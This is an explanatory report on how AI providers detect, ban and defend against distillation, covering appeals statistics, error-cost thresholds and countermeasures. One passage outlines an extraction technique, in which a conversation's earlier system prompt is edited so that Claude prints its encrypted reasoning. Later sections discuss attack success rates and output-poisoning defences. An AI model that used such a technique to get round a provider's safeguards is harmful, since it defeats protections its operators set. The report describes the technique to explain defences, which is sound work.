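An anonymous poster made the best-known complaint about this step on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, on November 24, 2026, asking how a company could prove that it wasn't distilling Anthropic's models. According to the poster, Anthropic had accused the company of collecting Claude's answers to train its own model and had given it 24 hours to show otherwise. The company said it trained no models and suspected that the accusation was prompted by its regression benchmarks, which run automatically whenever it changes its AI settings.

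The post received over 450 points and almost 100 direct replies, but nobody has verified it. Cornelißen reports that the poster didn't publish Anthropic's message or return to the discussion, and that Anthropic hadn't commented publicly by November 26. Several people who replied suspected a leaked key. In another unverified account, a user said Anthropic's system had flagged an AI agent for "reasoning extraction" while the agent was working on tax forms.

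If the account is accurate, 24 hours is a short time for a customer to reply. The engineer who wrote the tests may be on holiday, and a small company may need a day just to find the right logs. The provider has reason to hurry, since a large campaign can collect many answers in a day. But the provider can restrict the suspicious traffic immediately and still give the customer a week to reply.

The wording of the question matters as much as the deadline. A company can answer "Which program sends 1,000 maths problems a day from your server, where do you store the answers, and have you trained a model on them?", but it can't easily prove that it isn't distilling.

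The tutoring company might reply that it runs a test of 250 questions four times a day to check that the app still solves them correctly. The provider can then count how many different questions the company sent. The same 250 every day would fit the explanation, but 30,000 different questions in a month would need further explanation. A specific claim that the provider's own records confirm is much better evidence than a general denial.

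Anthropic could test the Hacker News company's explanation in the same way. If the explanation is true, bursts of traffic should follow changes to the company's settings, and the questions should largely repeat. Anthropic could check the repetition itself and ask the company when it made the changes.

### What a customer can offer as proof

Cornelißen recommends that companies keep several kinds of evidence before anyone accuses them. Each helps with a different part of the investigation:

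- **Separate keys for each purpose.** If production, tests and benchmarks use different keys, the provider can see which one sent the flagged requests, and the customer can switch off that key alone. But the customer chooses the labels, and an extractor can call a key "benchmarks".
- **Logs of volume, purpose and the program responsible.** The provider can compare these with its own records of times and tokens. Invented logs would have to match those records.
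- **Test code with its history.** Programmers usually keep code in Git, a system that records each change with its author and date. The history can show that a test existed months before the accusation. People can alter dates in their own copy, so a record held by an outside hosting company is better.

A customer can also explain where the outputs go. The tutoring company could show that it saves each answer in a results table, compares it with the correct solution and deletes it after 90 days.

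None of this proves that the company trained no model. Somebody could copy the results table to another computer before the 90 days are up without the provider seeing it. The company could show its computing bills, but they cover only the computers it chooses to disclose. It could also run a genuine test and later train a model on the data. No set of documents can rule out every such possibility, so even an honest customer can't meet a provider's demand for proof.

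The evidence can still change the probability a great deal. In an invented example, a flagged account has a 31% chance of being used for extraction. Half of honest customers can produce test code whose history matches the traffic, and 5% of extractors can fake it. Producing the code lowers the probability of extraction to about 4%, while failing to produce it raises the probability only to about 46%, because many honest customers don't keep good records. Having the evidence should therefore count for more than lacking it, as with registered research accounts.

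### Have a person decide

The investigation ends with a choice among several explanations. The customer may be innocent, a thief may have used its key, or one of its users may be extracting the model. The customer may also have broken a narrower rule, for example by training an email sorter on Claude's answers without permission. The evidence supports a ban for extraction only if the customer itself is extracting.

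A program that scores accounts can't easily make these distinctions, and neither can a reviewer who sees only the score. The reviewer also needs the sample of ordinary requests, the customer's reply and the evidence against extraction. The reviewer should write down which explanation fits best and why, so that a second reviewer can check the reasoning if the customer appeals.

Reading every case isn't practical for the largest groups of fake accounts. At half an hour each, 20,000 accounts would take 10,000 hours, or a week's work for 250 people. For accounts that use stolen cards and disposable email addresses, a person could approve the rule that connects them and check a random sample. Customers with a verified business should get an individual decision.

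Anthropic says it blocks requests and bans the associated accounts when it is "confident" that the requests belong to an illicit campaign. It doesn't say whether a person makes that judgment. The company has often closed accounts within two hours of a campaign's start, which leaves little time to contact anyone.

### What the forum complaints can show

Two other customers on OpenAI's forum describe bans for "Distillation". In *Account Banned for "Distillation"*, Yobelock describes building a program that rewrote marketing copy and then cleaned up the result. Yobelock had used OpenAI's own evaluation platform and run more than 100 automated tests. In *Account Deactivated for "Distillation"*, Tommy (2026) says the account was used only for academic research, learning, drafting documents and help with code, and denies sharing it or making large-scale automated requests.

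A hundred tests would be very few for an extraction campaign. If Yobelock's account is complete, the tests alone were a poor reason for a ban. But OpenAI may have seen something that isn't in the post, such as a stolen key or a link to other accounts. Tommy's case is harder to assess because a private user has no test code or business records to show.

All four forum accounts, like the one on Hacker News, are one-sided and unverified. They suggest that OpenAI has given "Distillation" as a reason for banning people who deny it, and that some of those people had ordinary uses that could resemble extraction. They don't establish that any of the bans was wrong, because an extractor who wanted to be unbanned could write the same post.

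Readers also can't estimate an error rate from the posts, because nobody knows what share of wrongly banned customers post on the forum. If OpenAI banned 10,000 coordinated accounts a week, an error rate of 1% would mean 5,200 mistakes a year, and four complaints would be consistent with that rate or a far lower one. OpenAI's forum software closed two of the four discussions after 24 hours, so readers can't learn how those cases ended.

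### How appeals work

OpenAI tells customers to appeal through the link in the email announcing the ban, or through a web form if they can't access the email. It asks for:

- the user and organisation IDs
- an explanation of how the customer used the account
- the dates of any suspected break-in
- details of charges the customer didn't recognise
- any steps taken to fix the problem

This list works fairly well for a customer whose key was stolen, but less well for one accused of distillation, which the same page doesn't include among the reasons for a ban. OpenAI doesn't specifically ask for test code or an explanation of where the outputs go, so a customer should volunteer both.

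The forum posts describe practical obstacles to appealing a ban. dima7711 replied to the ban email, as it instructed, and got an automatic message saying that OpenAI couldn't find the account. Yobelock reports a similar problem and about six weeks without a clear answer. An OpenAI employee then apologised and moved the conversation to a private support ticket, so the result isn't public. The company with the replaced key opened a second account while it waited, and OpenAI banned that one for "Recidivism". A business with a broken product has an honest reason to open another account, but extractors also open new accounts after a ban, so doing so during an appeal is risky.

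A customer may get only one full review. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026) quotes OpenAI's support team as saying it can't override or re-review a final appeal decision. Madbaron believed that no person had looked at the case, but an OpenAI employee replied that a specialised team had reviewed it manually. In *Account Deactivated* (2026), a user says OpenAI first called a ban an error and promised to restore access, but never did and later rejected the appeal. That account is also one-sided. Since a quick, incomplete appeal may use up the only chance, a customer should collect logs and test history before filing.

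Anthropic's procedure, described in *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, requires customers to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. If Anthropic has paused an organisation because of unusual activity, members can click "Request a review". API customers may first receive a warning, which they can dispute by email. Anthropic bases warnings on violation thresholds for the whole account, so one misused key could lead to a warning for a company whose other keys are fine.

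### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes its totals every six months. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the figures for the first half of 2026. The table also includes figures from *Platform Security* (2025), the August 2025 edition and the January 2026 edition. The campaign site No AI Lockout reproduces Anthropic's appeal figures for late 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
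|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Neither percentage is an error rate. Dividing reversals by bans counts every unappealed ban as correct, although some honest customers give up or never see the email. Dividing by appeals may overstate the error rate, because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. The data therefore don't support applying the 10.6% to all 11.4 million bans, which would give about 1.2 million mistakes.

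A reversal doesn't always mean the original decision was wrong, either. Anthropic might restore a customer who replaced a leaked key, even though the flagged requests were extraction. It may also reject a valid appeal from somebody who can't document their work. Some appeals decided in one half-year probably concern bans from the previous one.

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals each rose about eightfold, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously or corrected one large error, but the totals don't show which. They also cover bans for every reason, including fraud and use from unsupported countries, so they don't show how often Anthropic reversed a ban for distillation.

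### The mistakes that companies have admitted

OpenAI has acknowledged that an "issue" caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) lists the incident as lasting 2 hours and 42 minutes on June 5. OpenAI restored the accounts and emailed their owners. In the Madbaron discussion, an OpenAI employee later gave the date as July 5, apparently by mistake, and said the company had banned Madbaron a day before the larger incident. On June 25, OpenAI reported another error, which affected subscriptions rather than bans, in *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026). Neither notice mentions distillation.

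机器之心 describes another case that didn't involve distillation, in which OpenAI misjudged a security researcher's work. OpenAI banned the researcher for "Cyber Abuse" after they had done reverse engineering, then admitted the mistake, apologised and restored the account 11 days later.

On November 8, many ChatGPT users reported sudden bans, and some said OpenAI had linked them to accounts it had already banned. Commentators suggested resale, shared accounts and distillation as possible reasons. According to 第一财经's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026), OpenAI's support account directed users to the appeal process without explaining the bans or admitting an error. The episode therefore doesn't confirm that OpenAI mistakenly banned users for distillation.

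Google's admitted mistake in November had a different cause. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that a developer lost his whole Google account while trying to use Antigravity, one of Google's AI products. Google blamed its hijacked-account detection systems and said the suspension had nothing to do with AI use. It also said that when someone misuses Gemini or Antigravity, it disables only that service, after a warning. By contrast, dima7711 reports that OpenAI's ban over the chat app also blocked a personal ChatGPT account with hundreds of saved conversations.

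## What a wrong ban costs

A provider that is still unsure after an investigation risks either banning an honest customer or letting an extractor continue. How sure it should be before banning depends on what each mistake costs. Anthropic's 2026 prospectus, the document it had to file before selling shares to the public, contains some of the figures needed to estimate those costs.

### What the provider loses

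The most obvious loss is the customer's future payments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Over the previous twelve months, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000. Of these, more than 1,900 had brought in over $1 million, and about 250 over $10 million.

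A few customers are far larger than that. Two unnamed companies each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 (McEachran, 2026, *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*), or about $550 million each (量子位, 2026, *Anthropic招股书，全招了*). In the first nine months of 2026, no customer exceeded 10%, and the five largest together made up about 25%. Revenue for those months was about $33.2 billion, so each of the five paid roughly $1.7 billion on average, or $6 million a day.

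A wrong ban costs the provider less than the lost revenue, because it no longer has to serve the banned customer. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.28 billion. That is about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, so losing a customer who pays $2.35 million a year would cost Anthropic about $2 million a year. The loss may be smaller still while computing capacity is scarce. Anthropic spent $5 billion on expensive short-term computing in the third quarter, and if a large customer left, it could rent less or sell the spare capacity to someone else.

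Anthropic's customers have committed to relatively little future spending. As of June 2026, the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, less than two months' revenue at the third-quarter rate. Kahn reports that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, so a wrongly banned customer may leave permanently even if Anthropic lifts the ban the next morning. Others have promised a minimum spend over several years in return for lower prices, but a provider would have trouble enforcing that minimum against a customer it had wrongly banned. Anthropic hasn't published individual customers' commitments.

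Contract claims from customers on Anthropic's standard terms probably add little to the cost of a wrong ban, because those terms strictly limit the company's liability. Large customers may negotiate better terms, but neither those contracts nor any payments to wrongly banned customers are public.

Providers don't publish the cost of support work. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. If each took half an hour of work at $50 an hour, they would cost $25 each, or about $10 million in total. A dispute with a large customer would also involve lawyers and senior managers, but even if it cost $25,000, losing the customer would cost far more.

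The hardest loss to estimate comes from other customers who hear about the ban and start using a second supplier, and no provider has published how much business it has lost this way. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic's warning that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections. A widely reported wrong ban might have the same effect. Large organisations can switch quickly. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the US Department of War had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models since the dispute began, and would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider". The department had political reasons to hurry, so an ordinary company would probably move more slowly.

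### What the customer loses

No provider has publicly admitted to mistakenly banning a large, established customer for extraction. The best-documented cutoffs had other causes, but they show what happens when a business loses access to a model.

The coding tool Windsurf lost most of its Claude access in June 2025, with less than a week's notice according to the *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) from Cognition, which now owns Windsurf. Other suppliers of Claude couldn't provide enough capacity in time. Windsurf stopped giving free users direct access to Claude, told them to connect their own Anthropic accounts instead, and cut the price of using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Paying users had direct access to a newer Claude model by July 16, about six weeks later.

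Cursor, another coding tool, got much longer to prepare. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX, which had bought Cursor, that it intended to stop supplying models on November 12. The 76 days' notice was the most the contract provided for. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the company couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. Cursor also depended on OpenAI much less than Windsurf had on Anthropic. Its chief executive said OpenAI's models handled roughly 5% of user traffic, according to Inzonex's *OpenAI cuts off Cursor after the SpaceX acquisition*. OpenAI's decision also gave a rival an opportunity. Within hours, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing power for Claude inside Cursor, according to the State of AI.

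A sudden outage is worse for a company built around one model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all customers. Legion, a start-up that builds AI tools for lawyers, sued the government. TechSpot reports that Legion's Canadian developers remained cut off even after Anthropic restored Fable 5 with nationality checks. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that it could never regain its lost competitive ground, though a plaintiff seeking an urgent court order has reason to describe its losses strongly. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5.

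Even a customer that finds another model quickly has to adapt its prompts to the new model and test them again. DoorDash's engineers made more than ten revisions for each use case, and a company that switches models may have to repeat some of that work. None of the companies in these cases has published what this rework cost.

Customers can also lose data. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) describes unverified complaints that saved chats and memories had become inaccessible. A business that uses an API usually stores the answers on its own computers, but it might lose batch job results it hadn't yet downloaded.

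Losing prepaid credit may be the smallest cost of a wrong ban for a large company, but it can be the most annoying for an individual. The researcher whom Midjourney banned three times said it cost him nearly $300. AI providers haven't published how much unspent credit banned customers lose or get back.

### What a missed campaign costs

No provider has published a dollar figure for the harm from a missed extraction campaign either. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warns in its prospectus that copying could make Claude less distinctive, help competitors launch cheaper products and reproduce Claude's abilities without its safety controls. Anthropic also says it could face regulatory action if it fails, or appears to fail, to keep foreign state actors from misusing its technology.

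Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that US labs spend billions on training and try to recover the money through subscriptions and API fees. A rival makes this harder by copying the resulting abilities and giving them away. Extractors pay for some of their answers, but at one cent per exchange, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure would have brought in only $160,000.

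Nobody outside the labs knows how much those exchanges helped. Sokhansanj asks whether distillation improves models already near the frontier or mostly helps smaller ones, and whether freely available open-weight models could provide the same benefit. If they could, stopping an extractor would achieve little. Just Security supports sanctions but concedes that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside. The gain probably varies with the ability being copied and how well the lab can use the data.

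Sokhansanj's best evidence is DeepSeek's small number of known exchanges with Claude, but Anthropic could count only the Claude exchanges it detected. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had also developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, so DeepSeek may have learned much more from OpenAI's models than from Claude.

The evidence that distillation causes serious harm is also incomplete. Anthropic's totals count the answers the labs collected but don't measure how much the labs' models improved. Khilar's student model improved at maths from a very low starting score, and a model that already solves most of those problems would have much less to gain.

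The cost of failing to ban an extractor is the harm that a ban would have prevented. If an operator replaces its banned accounts within hours, as Just Security says happened in the February campaigns, a ban may prevent only a few hours of extraction. Other defences also reduce how much data a missed extractor can take. The low end of Anthropic's October estimate is a 90% reduction. If harm is proportional to the data taken, that would reduce the cost of missing an extractor from $500,000 to $50,000.

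### How sure a provider should be before it bans

Let p be the probability that the account is extracting. L_ban is the loss from banning an honest customer, and L_miss is the loss from leaving an extractor alone. On average, each choice costs:

- ban: (1 − p) × L_ban
- leave alone: p × L_miss

A ban is the cheaper choice when p × L_miss is greater than (1 − p) × L_ban. Rearranging gives the rule:

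ban only if p > L_ban / (L_ban + L_miss)

Suppose a wrong ban would cost the provider $2 million and a miss would cost $500,000. The threshold is 2,000,000 / 2,500,000, or 80%. For an account worth $200 to the provider, with the same cost for a miss, it is 200 / 500,200, or about 0.04%. (The dollar amounts are invented.)

The rule also shows how much a careful review is worth. Suppose a flagged account has a 31% chance of being an extractor, as in the earlier example. Without a review, the cheaper choice for the large customer is to leave the account alone, at an average cost of 0.31 × $500,000, or $155,000. A review that reliably found the truth would be worth up to that amount. For the small account, the cheaper choice is a ban, at an average cost of 0.69 × $200, or $138, which might justify half an hour of a reviewer's time but not a week of emails.

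A provider that counts only its own losses has good reason to investigate large customers thoroughly and to ban small ones on weak evidence.

Taken literally, though, the 0.04% threshold is absurd. It is below the earlier base rate of 0.05%, so it would justify banning every small customer without waiting for an alarm.

The calculation goes wrong by assigning $500,000 of harm to each small account. If that is the harm from a whole campaign with 25,000 accounts, each account's average share is only $20, and the threshold for banning one account on its own is 200 / 220, or 91%. If the provider has linked 1,000 accounts and can stop the campaign by banning them all together, a correct ban prevents the full $500,000 of harm, while a wrong one loses the $200,000 that the accounts would be worth if they were honest. The threshold for banning the group is therefore 200,000 / 700,000, or about 29%.

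A small account can occasionally do much more harm than its size suggests. A lab sent 12,000 requests looking for ways to make Claude reveal its reasoning. At one cent each, one account could have sent them all for $120. But a provider shouldn't assume that every small account is this dangerous.

### Do providers really treat small customers this way?

The available evidence is consistent with the prediction about small accounts, but doesn't prove it. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Spending half an hour reviewing each one would have taken 5.7 million hours, or about 5,700 people working full-time for six months, so software almost certainly made most of those decisions. 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026) concludes from the low success rate of appeals that Anthropic would rather punish ten thousand innocent users than let one offender escape.

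That conclusion goes too far, because the total includes bans for every reason, and software can ban an account on strong evidence, such as a stolen payment card. 新智元 also argues that most of the people who appealed were heavy users who relied on Claude for work, but it offers no data on who they were. Small customers have also complained of being banned without a clear explanation, which fits the prediction, but their complaints are unverified.

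Large customers haven't always been treated patiently either. Cursor got 76 days, but Windsurf got less than a week. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership, effective immediately. *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* (Hughes, 2025) reports that Anthropic expected to lose some business to rivals. An executive put the effect on revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). A loss of $200 million would have been about 4% of that year's revenue, so Anthropic was willing to lose large customers for reasons other than immediate profit.

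But these cases don't test the rule directly, because it applies when a provider is unsure what an account is doing. Anthropic and OpenAI knew whom they were cutting off and had decided not to serve them. There are no public cases of a large customer losing access over a mistaken extraction alarm, which fits the prediction better. That could also simply be because large companies are easier to identify and may settle disputes privately.

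A better test would compare the share of bans that are mistakes across customers of different sizes. If the prediction is right, that share should be larger for small accounts. Anthropic could publish separate reversal rates for customers who pay less than $1,000 a year and those who pay more than $100,000. Even then, large companies might win more appeals because they have staff to collect the evidence.

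### Including the customer's loss

A customer can lose far more from a ban than the provider does. Suppose a wrong ban loses the provider an account worth $200 and closes the customer's app for two weeks, costing the customer $20,000 in lost sales and rebuilding. The combined cost is $20,200.

| Case | Cost of a wrong ban | Cost of a miss | Ban only above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large customer | $2 million | $500,000 | 80% |
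| Large customer, after other defences cut the harm by 90% | $2 million | $50,000 | 98% |
| Small account, provider's loss only | $200 | $500,000 | 0.04% |
| Small account, including the customer's loss | $20,200 | $500,000 | 3.9% |
| Small account, with a $20 share of a campaign's harm | $200 | $20 | 91% |

Including the developer's loss raises the threshold from 0.04% to 3.9%. A provider using that threshold would still ban someone who is probably innocent, because the harm one small account can do is set at $500,000. With a more realistic figure for the harm, such as $5,000, the threshold would be about 80%.

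A provider that counts the customer's loss should also count the harm that an undetected extraction campaign does to people outside the company. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. If missing a campaign makes such harm more likely, the provider should require less evidence for a ban. That risk is a reason to act faster against an operator with dangerous aims and the means to train a strong model, but a poor reason to ban a developer whose only suspicious behaviour is asking for step-by-step answers.

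### How a milder response changes the rule

So far, the provider has had only two choices. Suppose it can also restrict the large customer's suspicious traffic while it investigates. If the customer is honest, the restriction costs $50,000 instead of $2 million. If the customer is extracting, the restriction prevents 60% of the $500,000 harm, leaving $200,000. (These figures are also invented.)

On average, restricting the traffic costs:

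(1 − p) × $50,000 + p × $200,000

The restriction is cheaper than doing nothing once p exceeds about 14%. A ban is cheaper than the restriction only when p exceeds about 91%, up from 80% when a ban was the only alternative to doing nothing. At the 31% probability from the earlier example, the restriction would cost about $97,000 on average, leaving the account alone would cost $155,000, and banning it would cost $1.38 million.

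## Responses short of a ban

A provider that wants to restrict a suspicious account while it investigates can do anything from sending an email to closing the account. An honest customer would hardly notice the mildest of these responses.

| Response | What it costs an honest customer | How easily the provider can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a question | An hour or so of somebody's time | Nothing to undo |
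| Checking identity | Paperwork, and a delay if access stops meanwhile | Access can return at once, but the provider has the documents |
| Lowering a rate limit | Late jobs, and errors in a live product | One change of a setting, though the lost time is gone |
| Withholding reasoning | Less to go on when an answer or an agent goes wrong | Easy for new answers; old ones may need another run |
| Refusing single requests | Gaps in the results, sometimes with a charge | The customer can try another model |
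| Suspending one key | One program stops | Minutes, once somebody decides |
| Closing the account | Every program stops, and data or credit may disappear | Often weeks, if the appeal succeeds |

The order is approximate. For example, a hospital would rather lose its testing key than have its live appointment service hit a tight rate limit at noon.

Rate limits suit batch jobs better than live products. If a retailer's nightly job takes five hours, halving its limit makes it take ten, but the results are still complete and correct. Meanwhile an extractor collects half as much data for each day the investigation lasts. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic sets stricter usage limits for accounts with recurring extraction attempts. Such limits do little against an operator who spreads the work over thousands of accounts. (Khilar's random slowdowns had a different aim, which was to find out whether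 accounts work together.)

### Withholding reasoning

Providers withhold full reasoning from nearly all customers, not just suspected extractors. According to AWS's *Extended thinking*, Claude 4 models return a summary of their reasoning, but customers pay for the full version. Anthropic can also return an empty thinking field at the same price. In 2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* told customers to contact the sales team in the "rare cases" where they needed Claude 4's full reasoning.

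O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it to supervise agents. He grants that it isn't always reliable, but says it often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. Without it, a developer may learn of the problem only after the agent has done damage.

It's unclear how much the measure hinders extraction. O'Shei describes an OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive security in which student models trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries. Both groups also had a little reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards for good results). But in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that simple attacks, using data anyone can easily get from current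 APIs, improved a student's reasoning as much as attacks that recover the full hidden reasoning.

The amount of reinforcement learning may explain the difference. If so, hiding reasoning would hold back a small company more than a large lab, which can afford the extra training.

### Refusing single requests, and charging for them

A refusal affects only one request, not the rest of the account. Anthropic advises customers to retry on a different model, because the same model will usually refuse the request again. Customers who build the retry into their own programs can redeem "fallback credit" for it, except after a refusal by Claude Haiku 5.5.

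Batch jobs need more care because Anthropic marks a refused request in a batch as "succeeded" and lists the refusal as the reason the answer stopped. A program that checks only for failed requests will miss the refusal. An insurer, for example, could find blank explanations in its claims records months later without knowing why.

Customers whose requests are wrongly refused may also have to pay for them. Radar Digital reports that on September 24, Anthropic resumed charging for certain requests that it blocks before Claude responds, including some blocked by its distillation classifiers. For most customers the charge would be tiny. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% and one cent per request, a customer who sends 100,000 requests would pay $1 for about 100 mistakes. But if the classifier wrongly flags the customer's template and refuses the whole batch, the customer could pay $1,000 without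 getting any responses.

Anthropic could refund customers whose requests it refused by mistake without helping extractors much. Charging for refusals keeps extractors from testing the classifier for free, which is a fair reason to charge, but a cent per request would hardly deter a lab.

### How preserved thinking works

Claude doesn't remember earlier requests, so with each new one the customer's program resends the system prompt (standing instructions), the list of tools Claude may use and all the earlier messages. It also returns the thinking blocks, which contain Claude's reasoning in encrypted form. Claude can build on that reasoning, but the customer can't read it.

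Extractors found a way around the encryption, which Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a support article, describes in outline:

1. Ask a hard question, and keep the answer with its encrypted thinking block.
2. Edit something earlier in the conversation, such as the system prompt.
3. Send the altered conversation back, so that Claude reads the block in its new setting and prints the reasoning.

The API now checks that each thinking block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if anything has changed.

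With this check, the API only tests whether the earlier conversation is the same, so Anthropic doesn't need to estimate anyone's intentions or choose an alarm threshold. An honest developer who gets the error can fix the program, which is much easier than proving that nobody trained a model. The check doesn't stop extractors who collect only final answers.

### The legitimate programs it breaks

Many honest programs also edit earlier parts of a conversation. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a program that runs for hours replaces its oldest messages with a summary, which is called context compaction. Any thinking block that came after those messages then fails the check. Anthropic expects this to be the most common reason customers change their code. As an alternative, it offers its own compaction feature, which summarises older turns and keeps the most recent ones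 word for word.

Injected reminders cause the same problem. If a developer keeps the current time in the system prompt, or a line naming the file the user has open, each update changes the text before every existing thinking block. The remedy in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* developer documentation is to add new material to the end of the conversation and leave the earlier parts unchanged.

Some programs also change the list of tools partway through, for example by offering a refund tool only after the user has logged in. Anthropic has a separate beta feature for this.

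Removing private information is harder to reconcile with the check. If a customer deletes a password or a patient's name from the history, Anthropic tells the customer to delete every later thinking block too. Claude then continues without that reasoning, which puts customers who protect their users' privacy at a disadvantage.

A developer who can't rewrite the program immediately can have the API drop the affected blocks. The request then succeeds, and the response lists the dropped blocks. The extraction technique still fails, because Claude can't print reasoning it hasn't received.

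Dropping blocks can significantly increase output tokens, so Anthropic recommends it only as a stopgap. Anthropic gives no figure, but in a hypothetical 40-turn job, an agent might need 500 reasoning tokens per turn when it can build on its earlier reasoning and 1,500 when it has to start afresh each time. The job would then use 60,000 reasoning tokens instead of 20,000. Some developers will save money by adapting to the check, though, because the API can reuse text it has already processed if the conversation is unchanged.

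### A phased start

Anthropic first applied the check to API accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, because it sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. That cutoff still applies to Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic applies the check to every account, according to its *Release notes*.

The starting date gave established customers time to adapt but treated similar customers differently. A start-up that opened its account on September 1 had to change its code immediately, while a rival that joined a day before the cutoff could wait. The rule also covers new projects on Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so an old customer could become subject to it by setting up a project for a new team. An extractor with old accounts could avoid the check by using Fable 5.1.

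### Tying reasoning to an account and a model

On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only the account that created a thinking block, or a linked account, can use it. If a block comes from an unlinked account, the API drops it without returning an error. This restriction protects any private information in the reasoning if a transcript leaks. It also makes transcripts harder for extractors to carry to new accounts after a ban.

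Anthropic automatically links accounts within the same parent organisation on its own platform, and within the same Amazon or Google organisation. A marketing agency with unlinked accounts for 30 clients would lose Claude's reasoning if it moved a conversation from one account to another. Claude would still answer, but it could take longer and use more tokens.

Anthropic also prevents earlier models from reading reasoning from Fable 5.1, because an extractor could otherwise take it to a model with weaker safeguards. A legitimate program that falls back on an older model after a refusal therefore loses the reasoning for that turn, but it can use the reasoning again when it returns to the newer model if it has kept the reasoning blocks.

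Faults in these checks can affect customers who have done nothing unusual. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) describes an incident on January 23, months before preserved thinking, in which the API rejected the signatures on thinking blocks. While engineers worked on a fix, Anthropic advised customers not to mix traffic between its own API, Amazon and Google. Many companies use more than one of these so that an outage at one doesn't stop their product.

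### The claimed fall of 90 to 99 percent

Preserved thinking was one of several measures in Anthropic's October post. Radar Digital lists the others as a two-stage classifier for requests that seek hidden reasoning, limits on moving reasoning between models and accounts, and stricter usage limits and bans. The claimed 90 to 99 percent fall in harvested data matches the statement in Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

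Anthropic based the figure on its own estimates of how many reasoning tokens distillers extracted on its platform. These estimates can miss extraction that Anthropic doesn't recognise. Suppose distillers were taking 110 million tokens a week, and Anthropic knew about 100 million. After the new measures, it finds only 5 million, but distillers have switched to other methods and take another 40 million undetected. Anthropic would report a fall of 95%, when the real fall was 59%.

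The measure also covers only reasoning, so an operator that switched from collecting reasoning to collecting finished code would count as a success. If Javaheri and colleagues are right about how much a student model can learn from ordinary API data, a 90% fall in reasoning tokens could reduce what the extractor gains by much less than 90%.

I think a large fall in this kind of extraction is plausible, because the new check blocks a technique that was common. But according to Radar Digital, Anthropic admits that it hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past all the measures together, and doesn't know how long the results will hold.

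O'Shei writes that in OpenAI's internal tests, attacks on protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's API also drops reasoning when someone edits an earlier message, and its classifiers scan what the model sends to outside tools for hidden reasoning. OpenAI combines model training with other safeguards, so the lower success rate doesn't show how much each one contributed. Even at 0.2%, an extractor who made 12,000 attempts of the same kind would succeed about 24 times.

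### Secretly worse answers

A provider could also give suspected extractors worse answers without telling them. The extractor would keep paying, learn nothing about the detector and train its model on bad data. An open refusal, by contrast, immediately shows the extractor which wording to avoid.

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) sorts defences that work on a model's output into perturbing it, poisoning it as training data and limiting the information in it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes the probabilities with which a model picks each next token. The method is designed to make the model's visible reasoning poor training material while keeping the model itself performing well. Dai and Dong's obscure facts are a cruder version of the same idea.

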